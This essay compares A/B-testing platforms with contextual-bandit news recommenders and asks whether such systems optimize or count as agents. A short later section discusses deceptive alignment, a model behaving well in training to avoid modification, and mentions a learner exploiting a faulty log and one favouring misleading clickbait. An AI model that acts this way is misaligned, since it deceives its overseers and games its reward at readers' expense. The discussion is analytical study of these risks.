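If few ideas work, a larger share of the apparent winners are flukes. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, calculate that share from the success rate $q$:

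$$P(\text{no real gain} \mid \text{win}) = \frac{0.025\,(1-q)}{0.025\,(1-q) + 0.8\,q}$$

Here 0.025 is the chance that an idea with no effect wins by luck at the usual 5% threshold, which is split between gains and losses. The test's *power*, its chance of detecting a real gain, is 0.8. At Airbnb's search team, with a success rate of 8%, 1,000 ideas would include 80 good ones, of which the tests would detect 64. Of the other 920, 23 would win by luck, so 23 of the 87 winners, or 26%, would be false. Many tests have too few users to reach a power of 80%, and the share then rises steeply:

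| Company | Success rate | False wins at 80% power | False wins at 20% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 5.9% | 20.0% |
| Bing | 15% | 15.0% | 41.5% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 22.0% | 52.9% |
| Airbnb Search | 8% | 26.4% | 59.0% |

These figures are rough, partly because the companies count success in different ways. The formula also treats harmful ideas as useless ones, which overestimates false wins because a harmful idea is less likely to win by luck. It underestimates false wins when teams retry an idea several times. Bing's relevance team guarded against flukes by repeating each successful experiment and counting only the effect from the repeat toward its 2% goal.

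### The Bing ad headline

In 2012, a Microsoft employee suggested lengthening the headlines of Bing's ads by joining the title to the first line of the text below it. Program managers gave the idea low priority, and it stayed on a list of hundreds of ideas for more than six months. Then an engineer saw that the code would take only a few days to write and started a test without further debate.

Within hours, suspiciously high revenue triggered an automatic alert. These alerts usually mean a bug, such as double billing, but this increase was real. Revenue rose by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone, and the key measures of user experience did not get significantly worse. Microsoft repeated the experiment several times over a long period. Kohavi and Thomke call the change the best revenue-generating idea in Bing's history.

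Kohavi and Thomke tell the story to show how badly people judge ideas in advance. It also shows a limit of the platform, which could not test the long headline until an engineer wrote the code. Managers thought the idea had little value, so no one wrote it for six months. A bandit that explores gives some traffic to every action on its list, so it would have tried the headline early if someone had listed it. Bing runs more than 10,000 experiments a year, but Kohavi, Tang and Xu say that a simple change produces a gain this large only once every few years.

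### Platform and bandit compared

Both loops try options, measure the results and keep what scores well, but they differ in almost every detail:

| | Bandit loop | Platform loop |
|---|---|---|
| Time per update | minutes (5 at MSN) | weeks (42 days on average at Bing) |
| Source of options | a list that people supply | any change that staff or programs can build |
| Unit of randomization | usually the visit | usually the user, for the whole test |
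| Result | a policy that can treat each visitor differently | usually one version for everyone |
| Basis for selection | one reward | an OEC, guardrails and human judgment |
| Memory | model weights and a log | the product itself, test records and what staff remember |
| Human veto | over the list of actions, or by override | before each launch |

An average Bing experiment took 42 days, long enough for MSN's bandit to deploy about 12,000 new models. Policies for a news page go out of date within days, while a better checkout form can stay in place for years.

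The product's code is the main record of a platform's past tests, but it keeps only the changes that shipped. Rejected changes are recorded only in archives and people's memories. Some companies use those archives systematically. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer report that Microsoft's platform uses past results to estimate the probability that a new effect is real. *Evaluating A/B Testing Methodologies via Sample Splitting* (2025) uses up to 13,602 past Amazon tests to compare rules for deciding what to ship.

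### Data efficiency

Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *A Multiworld Testing Decision Service*, an earlier account of Microsoft's bandit service, put numbers on the advantage of reusing a bandit's log over running a separate A/B test for each policy. With $N$ visits and $K$ policies to compare, the margins of error are at most about

$$\underbrace{\sqrt{\frac{C}{\epsilon N}\log\frac{K}{\delta}}}_{\text{reused log}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{C\sqrt{\frac{K}{N}\log\frac{K}{\delta}}}_{\text{separate traffic}}$$

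Here $\epsilon$ is the smallest probability with which the system chooses any action, $\delta$ is the accepted risk that any of the $K$ estimates falls outside its margin, and $C$ is a small constant. The factor $K$ appears with separate traffic because each policy gets only $N/K$ visits. With a reused log, $K$ appears only inside the logarithm, so the error grows with the square root of $\log K$, and the number of visits needed for a given precision grows with $\log K$.

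Suppose that $\delta$ is 5% and the number of policies rises from 10 to 1,000. Keeping the same precision takes 1.9 times as many visits with a reused log and 187 times as many with separate A/B tests. Agarwal and colleagues mention a realistic scenario in which a company could evaluate a billion policies with the data needed for 21 A/B tests.

This advantage shrinks as the $\epsilon$ in the first formula gets smaller. With 30 articles at MSN, $\epsilon$ is about 0.011, so the log needs about 90 times as many visits as it would if $\epsilon$ were 1. Ignoring the constants, reusing the log takes fewer visits than giving each policy its own traffic only when there are more than about 90 policies to compare.

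Reusing data also has no advantage when every policy is a single fixed option. Google once tested 41 shades of blue on its results page. If the system shows the shades equally often, $\epsilon$ is 1/41, and each visit provides evidence about only one shade, just as in an A/B test. But if Google had wanted to match shades to ten types of user, there would have been $41^{10}$ possible policies, more than ten thousand trillion. Testing each one separately would be impossible, but the data needed with reuse grows with the natural logarithm of that number, which is only about 37.

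A/B tests have two advantages that the formulas don't include. They can measure something new, such as a page design that isn't in any log. They can also detect effects that build up over repeated visits, because each user stays with one version, while inverse propensity scoring treats every visit as separate.

Most A/B tests also don't have to divide the traffic between them, because tests of unrelated features can run on the same people. In 2013 a typical Bing user was in about 15 experiments at once. The factor $K$ applies only to variants that compete for the same place. Popular pages still run short of traffic, as at Spotify, where more than 58 teams ran 520 experiments on the mobile home screen in one year.

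### Bandits that allocate traffic among variants

Some testing tools combine the two methods. People build the variants, as in an A/B test, but a multi-armed bandit divides the traffic. It may start with equal shares, then send more users to whichever variant is doing better. Fewer people see the poor variants, and a strong one can reach most users before anyone has decided to launch it. Anyone who wants to veto a variant then has to do so before the test starts or interrupt the test.

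Spotify's *Why We Use Separate Tech Stacks for Personalization and Experimentation* (2026) explains why the company avoids this method for its experiments. Most such bandits optimize a single metric and do not monitor guardrails. A variant that played only familiar songs could receive more and more traffic because people listened longer at first, even though it would reduce the discovery of new music and eventually satisfaction. Some bandits can optimize several objectives, but teams must first specify how much each one counts, which Spotify considers too complicated for most of its 300 or more teams. Bandits also lose their promised speed when the outcome is retention after several weeks, because they cannot adjust the traffic shares until those weeks have passed.

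Spotify adds that behaviour differs between weekdays and weekends, which can make the wrong variant look successful. Suppose variants A and B are equally good, and 5% of visitors buy something on weekdays and 10% at weekends. On weekdays each variant gets 500 visitors, and by chance A makes 24 sales and B makes 26. The bandit therefore gives B 90% of the 1,000 weekend visitors, and A makes 10 sales and B makes 90. Overall, A sold to 5.7% of its visitors and B to 8.3%, mostly because a larger share of B's visitors came at the weekend.

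Inverse propensity scoring corrects this error, giving 7.4% for A and 7.6% for B. A tool that records the probability of each choice can therefore shift traffic between variants and still compare them without bias.

Contextual bandits at Spotify are product features, and the company tests a new one as it would any other feature, by making it a variant in an A/B test.

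## Whether these systems optimize or were merely optimized

Both loops tend to raise a metric, but a thing can reliably produce a result without optimizing. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because someone searched possible designs for one that would. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) uses this example to distinguish what a system is for from what it pursues, if it pursues anything. A news recommender might be like the cap, optimized by engineers and a training program but not optimizing anything itself.

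### Three definitions

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, policies, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function that it explicitly represents. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on its internal algorithm, not its behaviour. Learning algorithms qualify because they search through possible parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. A network trained to classify images is generally not an optimizer, because it runs no search of its own, even though training optimized it for low error.

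This covers only one of the two kinds of optimization that Abram Demski distinguishes in *Selection vs Control* (2019). In *selection*, a process can try any option and get a score for it, and only the final output matters. Software that tests thousands of bridge designs in simulation is an example. In *control*, a process gets only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile flies its course once, and each turn affects where it ends up and which turns it can still make.

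Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an *optimizing system* by its behaviour instead of its algorithm. Such a system tends to move from a wide range of starting states to a much smaller set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way. One example is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent. If a programmer overwrites its current estimate mid-run, the next steps bring the estimate back toward the root. Most programs would crash or print a wrong answer after a change like this. The bottle cap fails this test because a water molecule moved outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in.

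Flint's definition is broad enough to include a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley. A review posted below the essay objects that the definition would also include runaway global warming, which "optimizes" for higher temperatures. Flint accepts the ball as a weak case and treats optimization as a matter of degree. A ball with a robot that lifts it over obstacles can overcome more disturbances than a ball alone.

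### The thermostat and the frozen click predictor

A thermostat set to 20 degrees compares that number with a sensor reading and switches the heating on or off. It represents its target explicitly but considers no alternatives, so it is not an optimizer in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues. For Demski, it is a simple controller. By Flint's definition, the thermostat, the heater and the room together form an optimizing system, because the room returns to 20 degrees after someone briefly opens a window, though the heater may not keep up if the window stays open all night in January.

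A frozen click predictor takes a visitor's features and an article, multiplies and adds, and returns the probability of a click. It is not an optimizer under any of the three definitions. Flint gives a similar network, one that recognizes faces in a single pass, as an example of an AI system that is not an optimizing system. If a fault changes one of the predictor's weights, nothing changes it back. The predictor also doesn't adapt to the news, which is why MSN's frozen policy had fallen to 46% of a fresh policy's click rate by the third day.

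The predictor does carry the results of earlier optimization. Beren Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, describes two ways to arrive at a good action. *Direct optimization* computes the answer afresh in each new situation, as a chess program does when it explores possible moves. *Amortized optimization* puts the effort into learning a function from past data, then applies that function cheaply to each new case:

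$$\text{direct: } a = \arg\max_{a'} u(x, a') \qquad\qquad \text{amortized: } a = f_\phi(x)$$

Here $u(x,a')$ is the value of action $a'$ in situation $x$, and $\phi$ denotes the parameters fitted in training. The click predictor is amortized. Strong game-playing programs combine the two methods, using a learned function to suggest promising moves and a search to compare them.

### Whether picking from a short list is a search

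For each visitor, LinUCB scores the options with a learned function and compares the scores. If that comparison counts as a search, even a LinUCB policy that has stopped learning is a small optimizer.

Read literally, Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer covers a contextual bandit that picks articles, because it has a space of, say, 30 articles, an explicit score, and a step that returns the highest-scoring article. Demski describes an extreme of selection in which evaluation takes so little computation that a program can "check all of them, and output the maximum directly". Some chess programs similarly use a hand-written search over learned estimates, and Hubinger and colleagues count those as optimizers.

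But the literal reading would also count image classifiers as optimizers, since they usually end by returning the highest-scoring label, perhaps out of a thousand. Hubinger and colleagues deny that classifiers in general optimize. Millidge classes Q-learning as amortized, although it too learns a value for each action and then normally takes the highest. The wiki page *Comparison of terms related to agency* notes that a system can select the highest-scoring action without necessarily searching for it. If visitors came in only ten types, for example, engineers could store ten answers in a table, and visitors would see the same page. A definition based on internal structure would count the program that compares scores as an optimizer, but not the table.

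Whether LinUCB optimizes or was merely optimized matters little, because it only compares scores for a short list of articles. Hubinger and colleagues suggest measuring optimization power by how many times a process halves its space of options. Picking one article out of 30 takes about 4.9 halvings. A chess program with 30 moves available at every turn has 27,000 sequences to compare at a depth of three moves, and it can look further ahead with more computing time. LinUCB is finished once it has compared 30 scores, so a computer a thousand times faster would choose the same article. It's fair to call this a search, but it covers only the articles that editors put on the list.

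Demski points out that a search inside a controller can do only as well as its model of the world allows. LinUCB always finds the option with the highest score, but its success with readers depends on the accuracy of its click estimates.

### Where the objective is

It is harder to say where a bandit represents its objective. The decision step is one candidate, but in LinUCB that step maximizes the sum of expected clicks and an uncertainty bonus, rather than expected clicks alone.

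LinUCB's learner minimizes the squared error of its predictions rather than maximizing clicks, so correctly predicting that nobody will click is as good as correctly predicting that everybody will. It uses a formula to calculate the best-fitting coefficients directly from the stored matrix and running totals, without trying out alternatives. Microsoft's learner fits the definition better, since it searches the possible settings of its model for a policy with a high estimated reward.

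The logging code defines that reward. At MSN, the joining service recorded whether a click arrived within ten minutes. If an engineer changed this rule to reward an article only when the reader spent a minute on it, the policy and learner code would stay the same, but the page would start to favour different stories. Flint calls this property *retargetability*, meaning that a small change gives an optimizing system a new target, as turning the dial does for a thermostat. A frozen policy would not respond to the new rule.

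The logging code is therefore the best candidate for the part that holds the objective, although it does no searching. In LinUCB, the elements that Hubinger and colleagues require of an optimizer are spread over several programs, so whether the system meets their definition depends on where one draws its boundary.

### Disturbing the two loops

Flint's test avoids that difficulty because it applies to the whole loop, including the readers. The target states are those in which most visitors see the article, among those the editors supplied, that similar visitors click most. One way to disturb the loop is to corrupt its records.

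Suppose a fault records 50 clicks from 100 showings for an article whose true click rate is 4%. The page will show the article often at first, but each showing adds correct data. After 4,500 more showings, the recorded rate has fallen to 5%, and a slightly better article can overtake it.

An error in the other direction is more serious. Suppose the log records no clicks from 10,000 showings of an article whose true click rate is 5%, while its best rival has a rate of 4%. In the version of LinUCB with only the constant feature and $\alpha = 0.2$, the better article scores 0.002. The page will not show it again while the rival is in the pool, so the error is not corrected. With epsilon-greedy exploration at MSN's rate, a pool of 30 articles and a simple running average, the article would still get about 1.1% of visits. It would need 40,000 more showings to overtake its rival, which would take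 about 3.6 million visits, or an hour at 1,000 visits a second. How well a bandit loop meets Flint's definition therefore depends heavily on how it explores.

Demski classes the bandit problem as control, because each choice brings a real gain or loss as well as information. Demski adds that one probably wouldn't want to train a neural network by gradient descent in a website's live code, since performance can drop sharply before it improves. MSN did something similar, but with a simpler linear model that it trained on separate machines.

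The platform loop is closer to selection. Staff can try an idea, drop it and come back to it a year later. The MSN team, for example, showed shopping offers to only 5% of American home-page users before abandoning them. The loop also has an explicit objective, the OEC, and Hubinger and colleagues include hill climbing among the ways an optimizer can search. People propose the options, software scores them, and usually other people decide, so the organization as a whole does the searching. A comment on Matthew Barnett's *Malign generalization without internal search* (2020) makes a similar point about ant colonies, which search by means of behaviour spread over many ants, whether or not any single ant searches.

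The platform loop can also recover from disturbances, but slowly. If a company ships a harmful change by mistake, a later test can lead to its removal only if somebody proposes removing it.

| Case | Searches against a represented objective | Selection or control | Returns to its target after a disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | no | control | yes, together with the heater and the room |
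| Frozen click predictor | no | neither by itself | no |
| LinUCB's decision step | only in a trivial sense | selection among scores, as part of a controller | no, unless learning continues |
| Bandit loop | yes, if its learner searches for a policy with high reward | control, with selection inside it | yes, if it explores enough |
| Platform loop | yes, with people doing part of the work | mostly selection | yes, if staff propose the repair |

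### "The policy does not search"

One argument for treating a recommender as merely optimized has three premises:

1. An optimizer must search internally for options that score high on an objective it represents.
2. The policy that picks the articles does not search, because it only applies weights that the learner has already set.
3. The policy is the system.

The argument that the system is not an optimizer because its policy does not search wrongly equates the policy with the system. The claim that the policy does not search is true of a click predictor and roughly true of LinUCB. The argument's definition of an optimizer is also open to dispute, since Demski and Flint both have reasons for wanting a wider one.

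For many machine-learning products, that equation is harmless. A company trains an image classifier, stops the training and ships the result. Hubinger and colleagues note that once training has finished, a model's output no longer depends on the objective that the training used. In a running bandit loop the output still does:

$$\theta_t = \arg\max_\theta \hat V_t(\pi_\theta), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_{\theta_t}(\cdot \mid x_t)$$

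$\hat V_t$ is the reward that the learner estimates from the log available at visit $t$, and $\theta_t$ is the setting with the highest estimated reward, which real learners only approximate. In a frozen policy, $\theta_t$ never changes. At MSN it changed every five minutes, so one reader's click could affect what other readers saw about 15 minutes later. The search for a better policy continued as long as the service ran, so the loop was an optimizer even by the narrow definition in the first premise.

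Flint would ask whether the whole system moves towards a target, and would reject the question of whether the policy itself is optimizing. A person working to make money needs a liver, but it makes little sense to ask whether the liver is optimizing for money. By the same reasoning, the loop around a policy may be optimizing even if the policy doesn't search.

The learner alone can't steer a page either, because its solutions change the page only through redeployment. Joar Skalse (2019), in *Two senses of "optimizer"*, distinguishes a program that solves an optimization problem from a system that pushes its environment in some direction. A linear program solver, which finds the highest or lowest value of a linear formula under linear constraints, can do the first without the second. So can a learner that runs on an old log if nobody deploys its results.

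### Searching over parameters instead of plans

Hubinger and colleagues explicitly include policies among the things an optimizer can search through. The argument's conclusion therefore can't be defended by replying that the learner searches only over the parameters of a policy, whereas a worrying optimizer would search over plans for the world. That distinction does have some force as a point about safety.

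With 30 articles, LinUCB learns 180 numbers, six coefficients per article, and every possible setting of them only determines how those articles are ranked for different visitors. No setting encodes a plan to alter the log or prevent an update. One of the main dangers that Hubinger and colleagues discuss is *deceptive alignment*, in which a model with a different objective behaves well during training to avoid modification. Such a model needs an objective that extends beyond the next update, some knowledge of the objective that training selects for, and an expectation that the threat of modification will end. LinUCB's linear model cannot represent any of these.

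A planner can also take an action it has never tried. Millidge argues that a direct optimizer with enough computing power can depart arbitrarily far from its past behaviour. A bandit has to wait for readers to click, so engineers have a chance to notice a bad tendency in the log as it develops.

The difference gives much less protection against a faulty reward or a faulty log. In Agarwal and colleagues' test with the marked article, the learner needed no plan to cheat, because a policy that copied the log had the highest estimate. Similarly, a learner can learn to favour misleading headlines without any representation of a disappointed reader, if those headlines are on the list and attract clicks. Barnett argues more generally that a system can competently pursue the wrong thing without any internal search.

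The protection also depends on what the parameters can express. Hubinger and colleagues expect that models able to represent a wider range of algorithms are more likely to contain a search of their own. With such a model, a learner that only adjusts parameters could produce a policy that makes plans. The Yahoo and MSN recommenders could do little more than rank news badly, mainly because they had a short list of approved articles and a small model. An operator could remove both limits, and the learner would still search only over parameters.

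## Whether these systems count as agents

A system can optimize without being an agent. Flint's ball, which rolls to the bottom of a valley, is a weak optimizing system, but few people would say it acts. Textbooks on reinforcement learning call the program that picks the actions an "agent", but they use the label without applying any test for agency. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that the field has standard mathematical models of the environment, including the contextual bandit, but no standard model of an agent. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several definitions of an agent, and a news recommender meets some of them but not others.

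### Adapting when actions have different consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as anything that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

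Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chose with probability $p = 0.75$ and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$ and otherwise on the left. The mouse's chances of getting it are

$$P(\text{cheese} \mid \text{right}) = pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.70, \qquad P(\text{cheese} \mid \text{left}) = (1-p)q + p(1-q) = 0.30.$$

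So the mouse goes right. If an experimenter lowers $q$ to 0.1 and the mouse learns this over repeated trials, the two chances swap and the mouse starts going left. It would also go left if the cheese stayed mostly on the right but the mouse slipped on the ice three times out of four.

The change has to last. If the experimenter moves the cheese in a single trial, after the mouse has set off, the mouse can't respond, so its behaviour doesn't show whether it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues therefore change the rule that places the cheese and compare the mouse's behaviour before and after, once learning has settled.

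A further experiment identifies the goal. If the mouse had the same chance of getting cheese wherever it stood, it would stop adjusting to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means of getting the cheese. From enough experiments of this kind, an algorithm can label each variable in a system as a decision, a goal or neither.

An ordinary thermostat fails the test because it would still switch the heater on in a cold room even if someone had rewired the heater to cool the room. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. Kenton and colleagues likewise count the training process in machine learning as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, because a frozen policy cannot adapt.

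An appendix to the paper applies the method to a bandit algorithm. The policy at one turn depends on the reward from the turn before, so a lasting change in the arms' rewards leads to a different policy. The method labels the choice of arm as a decision and the reward as its goal, so the bandit loop is an agent under this definition.

### A night when the clicks reverse

Suppose a news page leads with either a celebrity story or a foreign news story. Until midnight, 8% of visitors who see the celebrity story click on it, compared with 2% for the foreign story. After midnight the two rates swap, and the site receives no notice of the change.

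A frozen policy that ignores reading history keeps leading with celebrity stories, now at 2%, for as long as it runs.

The bandit loop adapts, at a speed that depends on how much weight the learner gives to old records. Take an epsilon-greedy system that keeps a running average for each kind of story. If it has records of $N$ visits from before midnight and $n$ from after, and the share of traffic that each kind gets has not yet changed, the average click rates are

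$$\text{celebrity: } \frac{0.08N + 0.02n}{N+n}, \qquad \text{foreign: } \frac{0.02N + 0.08n}{N+n}.$$

These are equal when $n = N$. With steady traffic, a page therefore takes as long to switch as the period its existing records cover, whether that is a day or a year. A learner that uses only the last hour of records would switch after about half an hour, plus the 15 minutes or so that MSN's system took to turn a click into a new policy.

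Nothing in the platform loop guarantees a quick response. Clicks fall in both groups of every running test, so the comparison between treatment and control may look normal. Someone has to work out why clicks fell, propose leading with foreign news and test the idea, a process that took 42 days on average at Bing. A test already under way may even favor the wrong variant. Suppose a variant with more celebrity stories raised clicks by 1% for the first ten days of a two-week test and lowered them by 1% for the last four. It would still be about 0.4% ahead overall, so the company might ship it even though it now lowers clicks.

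But staff can adapt to a change before collecting any data on it, which the bandit cannot do. Kenton and colleagues note that it is easy to tell people about a change in plain language. An editor who hears that readers are sick of celebrities can reorder the page, whereas the bandit can respond only after the page has lost clicks.

In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues therefore treat adaptation as a matter of degree. They propose measuring how quickly and how well a system adapts, and to which changes. They also borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's ranking of agents by whether they adapt through evolution, experience, planning or learning from others. The bandit loop adapts through experience. The A/B testing platform's cycle of variation and selection resembles evolution, but the platform's staff can also plan and learn from others.

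The range of changes matters because a learner may adapt to some but not others. A learner that never explores would stop showing its preferred story if that story began to do badly, but it would not discover that a story it wasn't showing had improved.

### Whether the test admits too much

If a thermostat is part of an agent once its designers are included, so is a bottle cap, because its factory would have made a wider cap for a wider bottle. Kenton and colleagues accept this kind of result and consider it an insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. But if almost any manufactured object qualifies this way, we learn little about a system itself from the fact that it qualifies.

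Programs that only make predictions also qualify as agents. Kenton and colleagues analyse an "actor-critic" system, in which a critic estimates the reward of each action and an actor picks the action with the highest estimate. Their method identifies both as agents, the critic with the goal of a small squared error and the actor with the goal of a high estimate. LinUCB has a similar division, with a regression that estimates clicks and a separate step that picks the highest score. When Kenton and colleagues model the actor and critic together as a single agent, they find that it has an incentive to influence the reward. They therefore consider it a mistake to conclude from the predictor alone that the whole system is not trying to influence readers.

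The algorithm can also produce false positives. Kenton and colleagues rule these out only under extra assumptions, including that every agent makes the best available choice in every situation. MSN's recommender does not meet that assumption because it randomized a third of its decisions. The case for calling it an agent in their sense therefore rests on the prediction that the page would come to favour foreign news after the reversal, rather than on their theorem.

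Kenton and colleagues' test is better for identifying what a process is directed at than for separating agents from everything else. The bottle factory and MSN's loop both pass, but it is more useful to know that the factory is directed at watertight bottles and the loop at clicks within ten minutes.

### Learning from effects on later inputs

The philosopher Fred Dretske held that agency requires learning. As Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out the theory, a type of behaviour $B$ counts as action under three conditions:

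1. Some internal state $R$ of the system correlates with a feature $E$ of its surroundings.
2. The system learns to produce $B$ when it is in state $R$.
3. It learns this partly because $R$ correlates with $E$.

For example, a bird that finds red pellets tasty may learn to peck at them. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view, and the bird learns to peck when in that state because the state correlates with red pellets.

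LinUCB meets these conditions too. If one of Yahoo's six user features is high for people who like sport, the system learns to show them football stories because that feature correlates with an interest in football. A frozen copy of the policy also qualifies, because the theory requires only that learning produced the link between state and behaviour.

Dennett questioned why agency should require learning, when evolution or design can produce the same link. Butlin replies that without this requirement, thermostats would be agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin calls his own reply unsatisfying but accepts the learning requirement for the sake of argument.

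Butlin's own objection is that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a program from 2012 that sorts images into 1,000 categories, develops internal patterns that correlate with pictures of pandas. It learns to answer "panda" because of that correlation, so it satisfies all three conditions, yet it pursues no goal. Butlin therefore proposes that an entity is an agent if and only if it meets two requirements:

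- Through a process that involves learning, it has come to give some of its outputs only in response to particular inputs.
- That process is sensitive to *instrumental value*. Information about how outputs lead to later inputs influences the process, and its function is to promote a specific form of feedback over episodes of interaction.

Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, meets both. It estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward to expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each step it adjusts that estimate in proportion to

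$$r + \gamma\,Q(s', a') - Q(s, a),$$

where $s'$ is the next situation and $a'$ the best action there. Because of the middle term, an action gets credit for leading to a good situation even if it earns nothing itself. A bandit learner has $\gamma = 0$, so the middle term disappears. It compares the reward it received with the reward it predicted, and what happens next makes no difference.

Suppose a reader visits a page twice. On the first visit, a quiz gets a click 5% of the time, and the reader then has a 5% chance of clicking on the second. An investigative article gets a click 4% of the time on the first visit but raises the chance on the second to 7%. Over both visits, the article yields 0.11 clicks and the quiz 0.10, so a Q-learner that gives full weight to the second visit would learn to show the article. If the second-visit chances were swapped, the quiz would yield 0.12 clicks and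 the article 0.09, and the Q-learner would switch to the quiz, whereas a bandit would show the quiz in both cases.

The textbook bandit is an intermediate case because it gets a score instead of the correct answer, like a reinforcement learner, but has no effect on its next input, like an image classifier. Butlin concludes that systems for solving bandit problems "are not generally agents", because the state of the environment does not change. Butlin is referring to bandits without contexts. In a contextual bandit, the context changes from visitor to visitor, but by assumption the system's actions do not cause the change, so Butlin's reasoning still applies.

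One could object that LinUCB's exploration is instrumental, because it shows an article with an uncertain click rate now to gain information that may bring more clicks later. But engineers wrote the formula for the uncertainty bonus and chose its weight, so the system did not learn that exploration can increase clicks. Butlin makes a similar point about a robot programmed to take an efficient route through a maze, whose moves are instrumental although it has learned nothing.

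A different reward could change the verdict. Butlin counts *Monte Carlo control* as sufficient for agency. This method averages the total reward that follows each action, without representing which situations the action leads to. A bandit whose reward includes later behaviour works in a similar way. Dream11's bandit, for instance, had long-term retention as part of its reward. If a contest makes users more likely to return, such a learner will favour it partly for its effect on later visits. Engineers could therefore bring a recommender closer to agency, in Butlin's sense, just by counting rewards over a longer period. (Whether bandits that learn only from clicks also come to exploit their effects on users is a separate question.)

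The platform loop meets Butlin's requirement more easily than the textbook bandit does. Each user sees the same version for the whole test, so if the OEC counts visits per user, a change that brings people back gets credit for their later visits. The process that selects changes is therefore sensitive to how outputs affect later inputs, as long as the effect appears before the test ends.

A drawback of Butlin's account is that two systems with identical behaviour can differ in agency. Suppose engineers freeze a policy that a Q-learner produced, then use supervised learning to train a second program that copies its choices exactly. Butlin counts the original as an agent and the copy as a non-agent, because only the original's learning was sensitive to instrumental value. No experiment on the live web page could tell the two apart. Butlin also accepts that "swampman", an imaginary perfect replica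 of a person that forms by chance in a swamp, would not at first be an agent.

Butlin (2023) allows for a range of forms of agency in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, and argues that systems that use a model of their environment to search ahead can do something that may reasonably be called acting for reasons. LinUCB and MSN's linear model do not search ahead in this way.

### Where the system ends

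Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that a system has agency only relative to a frame of reference. They start from four properties that definitions of agency commonly require, and argue that an observer has to make a choice before assessing any of them:

- *A boundary between the system and its surroundings.* At MSN, one could count the random number generator, the logging code and the editors as inside or outside.
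- *Being the source of its own actions.* The answer depends on which variables the observer includes. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer and the accuracy of its readings. With all three in the model, their method labels the blueprint as a decision. If the modeller leaves the blueprint out, it labels the thermometer as one.
- *A goal.* Any behaviour is consistent with some goal. One could say that a broken thermostat which always sets the temperature to 20 degrees has the goal of doing exactly that.
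- *Adaptation toward the goal.* A policy gives different outputs for different inputs, which could count as adapting. But it gives the same output whenever the same input recurs, so one could also call it a fixed rule.

This last choice affects the thought experiment about reversed clicks. MSN's context included the topics of each reader's earlier clicks. Suppose a frozen policy has learned to show people more of what they clicked before. After midnight, a reader clicks on a foreign news story further down the page, and on the next visit the page leads with foreign news, although no weight has changed. The system has adapted if the reading history is part of its memory, but if the history is an input, the policy has followed the same rule as before. The same question applies to language models, because users can teach them some things in the prompt while their weights stay fixed.

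Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but having to choose a frame doesn't make the choice arbitrary. Their argument is informal, and they leave open how to choose a frame. Some frames predict more than others. Opening a window and seeing whether the thermostat responds is enough to tell a working thermostat from a broken one. Treating MSN's policy as a fixed rule predicts the page only until the next model arrives, within about five minutes. Predicting what the page will show after a reversal requires a frame that includes the learner.

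It is also unclear how much the choice of variables matters in practice. In an online comment, Kenton expected that merging variables into coarser ones would not usually change whether a system contains any agency, but had no results to support this.

Including the staff causes a bigger problem. People are agents by any of these definitions, so almost any system that includes them will pass. Even a frozen policy passes if the boundary includes an engineer who will eventually retrain it. *Instrumental Robots* cites three conditions from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit and notes that they are easy to satisfy. The system needs states that depict its surroundings, states that specify how those surroundings should be, and the ability to intervene when the two do not match. A platform and its staff together meet these conditions because they have dashboards, an OEC and a procedure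 for shipping changes.

One could instead hold that all of a machine's agency depends on human agency, since people chose its goal and it acts on their behalf. *Interrogating artificial agency* replies that a machine with dependent agency can still act. The view also treats MSN's recommender and Bing's testing software alike, although they differ in how much they can do without people.

Software does most of the adapting in the bandit loop, while people do most of it in the platform loop. If all the staff left, MSN's recommender would keep reordering its existing articles in response to clicks, although it would get no new ones. Bing's platform would still shut down the most harmful experiments automatically, but no one would propose new variants or release the winning ones.

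### A profile instead of a verdict

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes agency along five dimensions, each with a minimal level and higher ones. Applied to these systems, the criteria give roughly the following profile:

| Dimension | Minimal level | Frozen policy | Bandit loop | Platform loop with staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | seeks certain states and maintains them when disturbed | doubtful | minimal | high |
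| Autonomy | starts activity without a prompt | none; waits for a page request | partial; retrains unprompted | high |
| Efficacy | affects the world without someone else's mediation | low at most; editors can override it | low; editors can override it | high |
| Planning | has learned sensitivity to instrumental value | none, after bandit training | none, in the textbook case | high |
| Intentionality | has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons | none | none | present in the staff |

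On the first dimension, Dung separates *habitual* from the more demanding *goal-directed* control. A habitual system learns the value of each action directly, while a goal-directed one separately represents what each action leads to and how valuable that outcome is. Psychologists test for the difference by making an outcome less valuable. If a rat has learned to press a lever for food and the food then becomes unappealing, the rat soon presses less if its behavior is goal-directed, but keeps pressing for a while if it is habitual.

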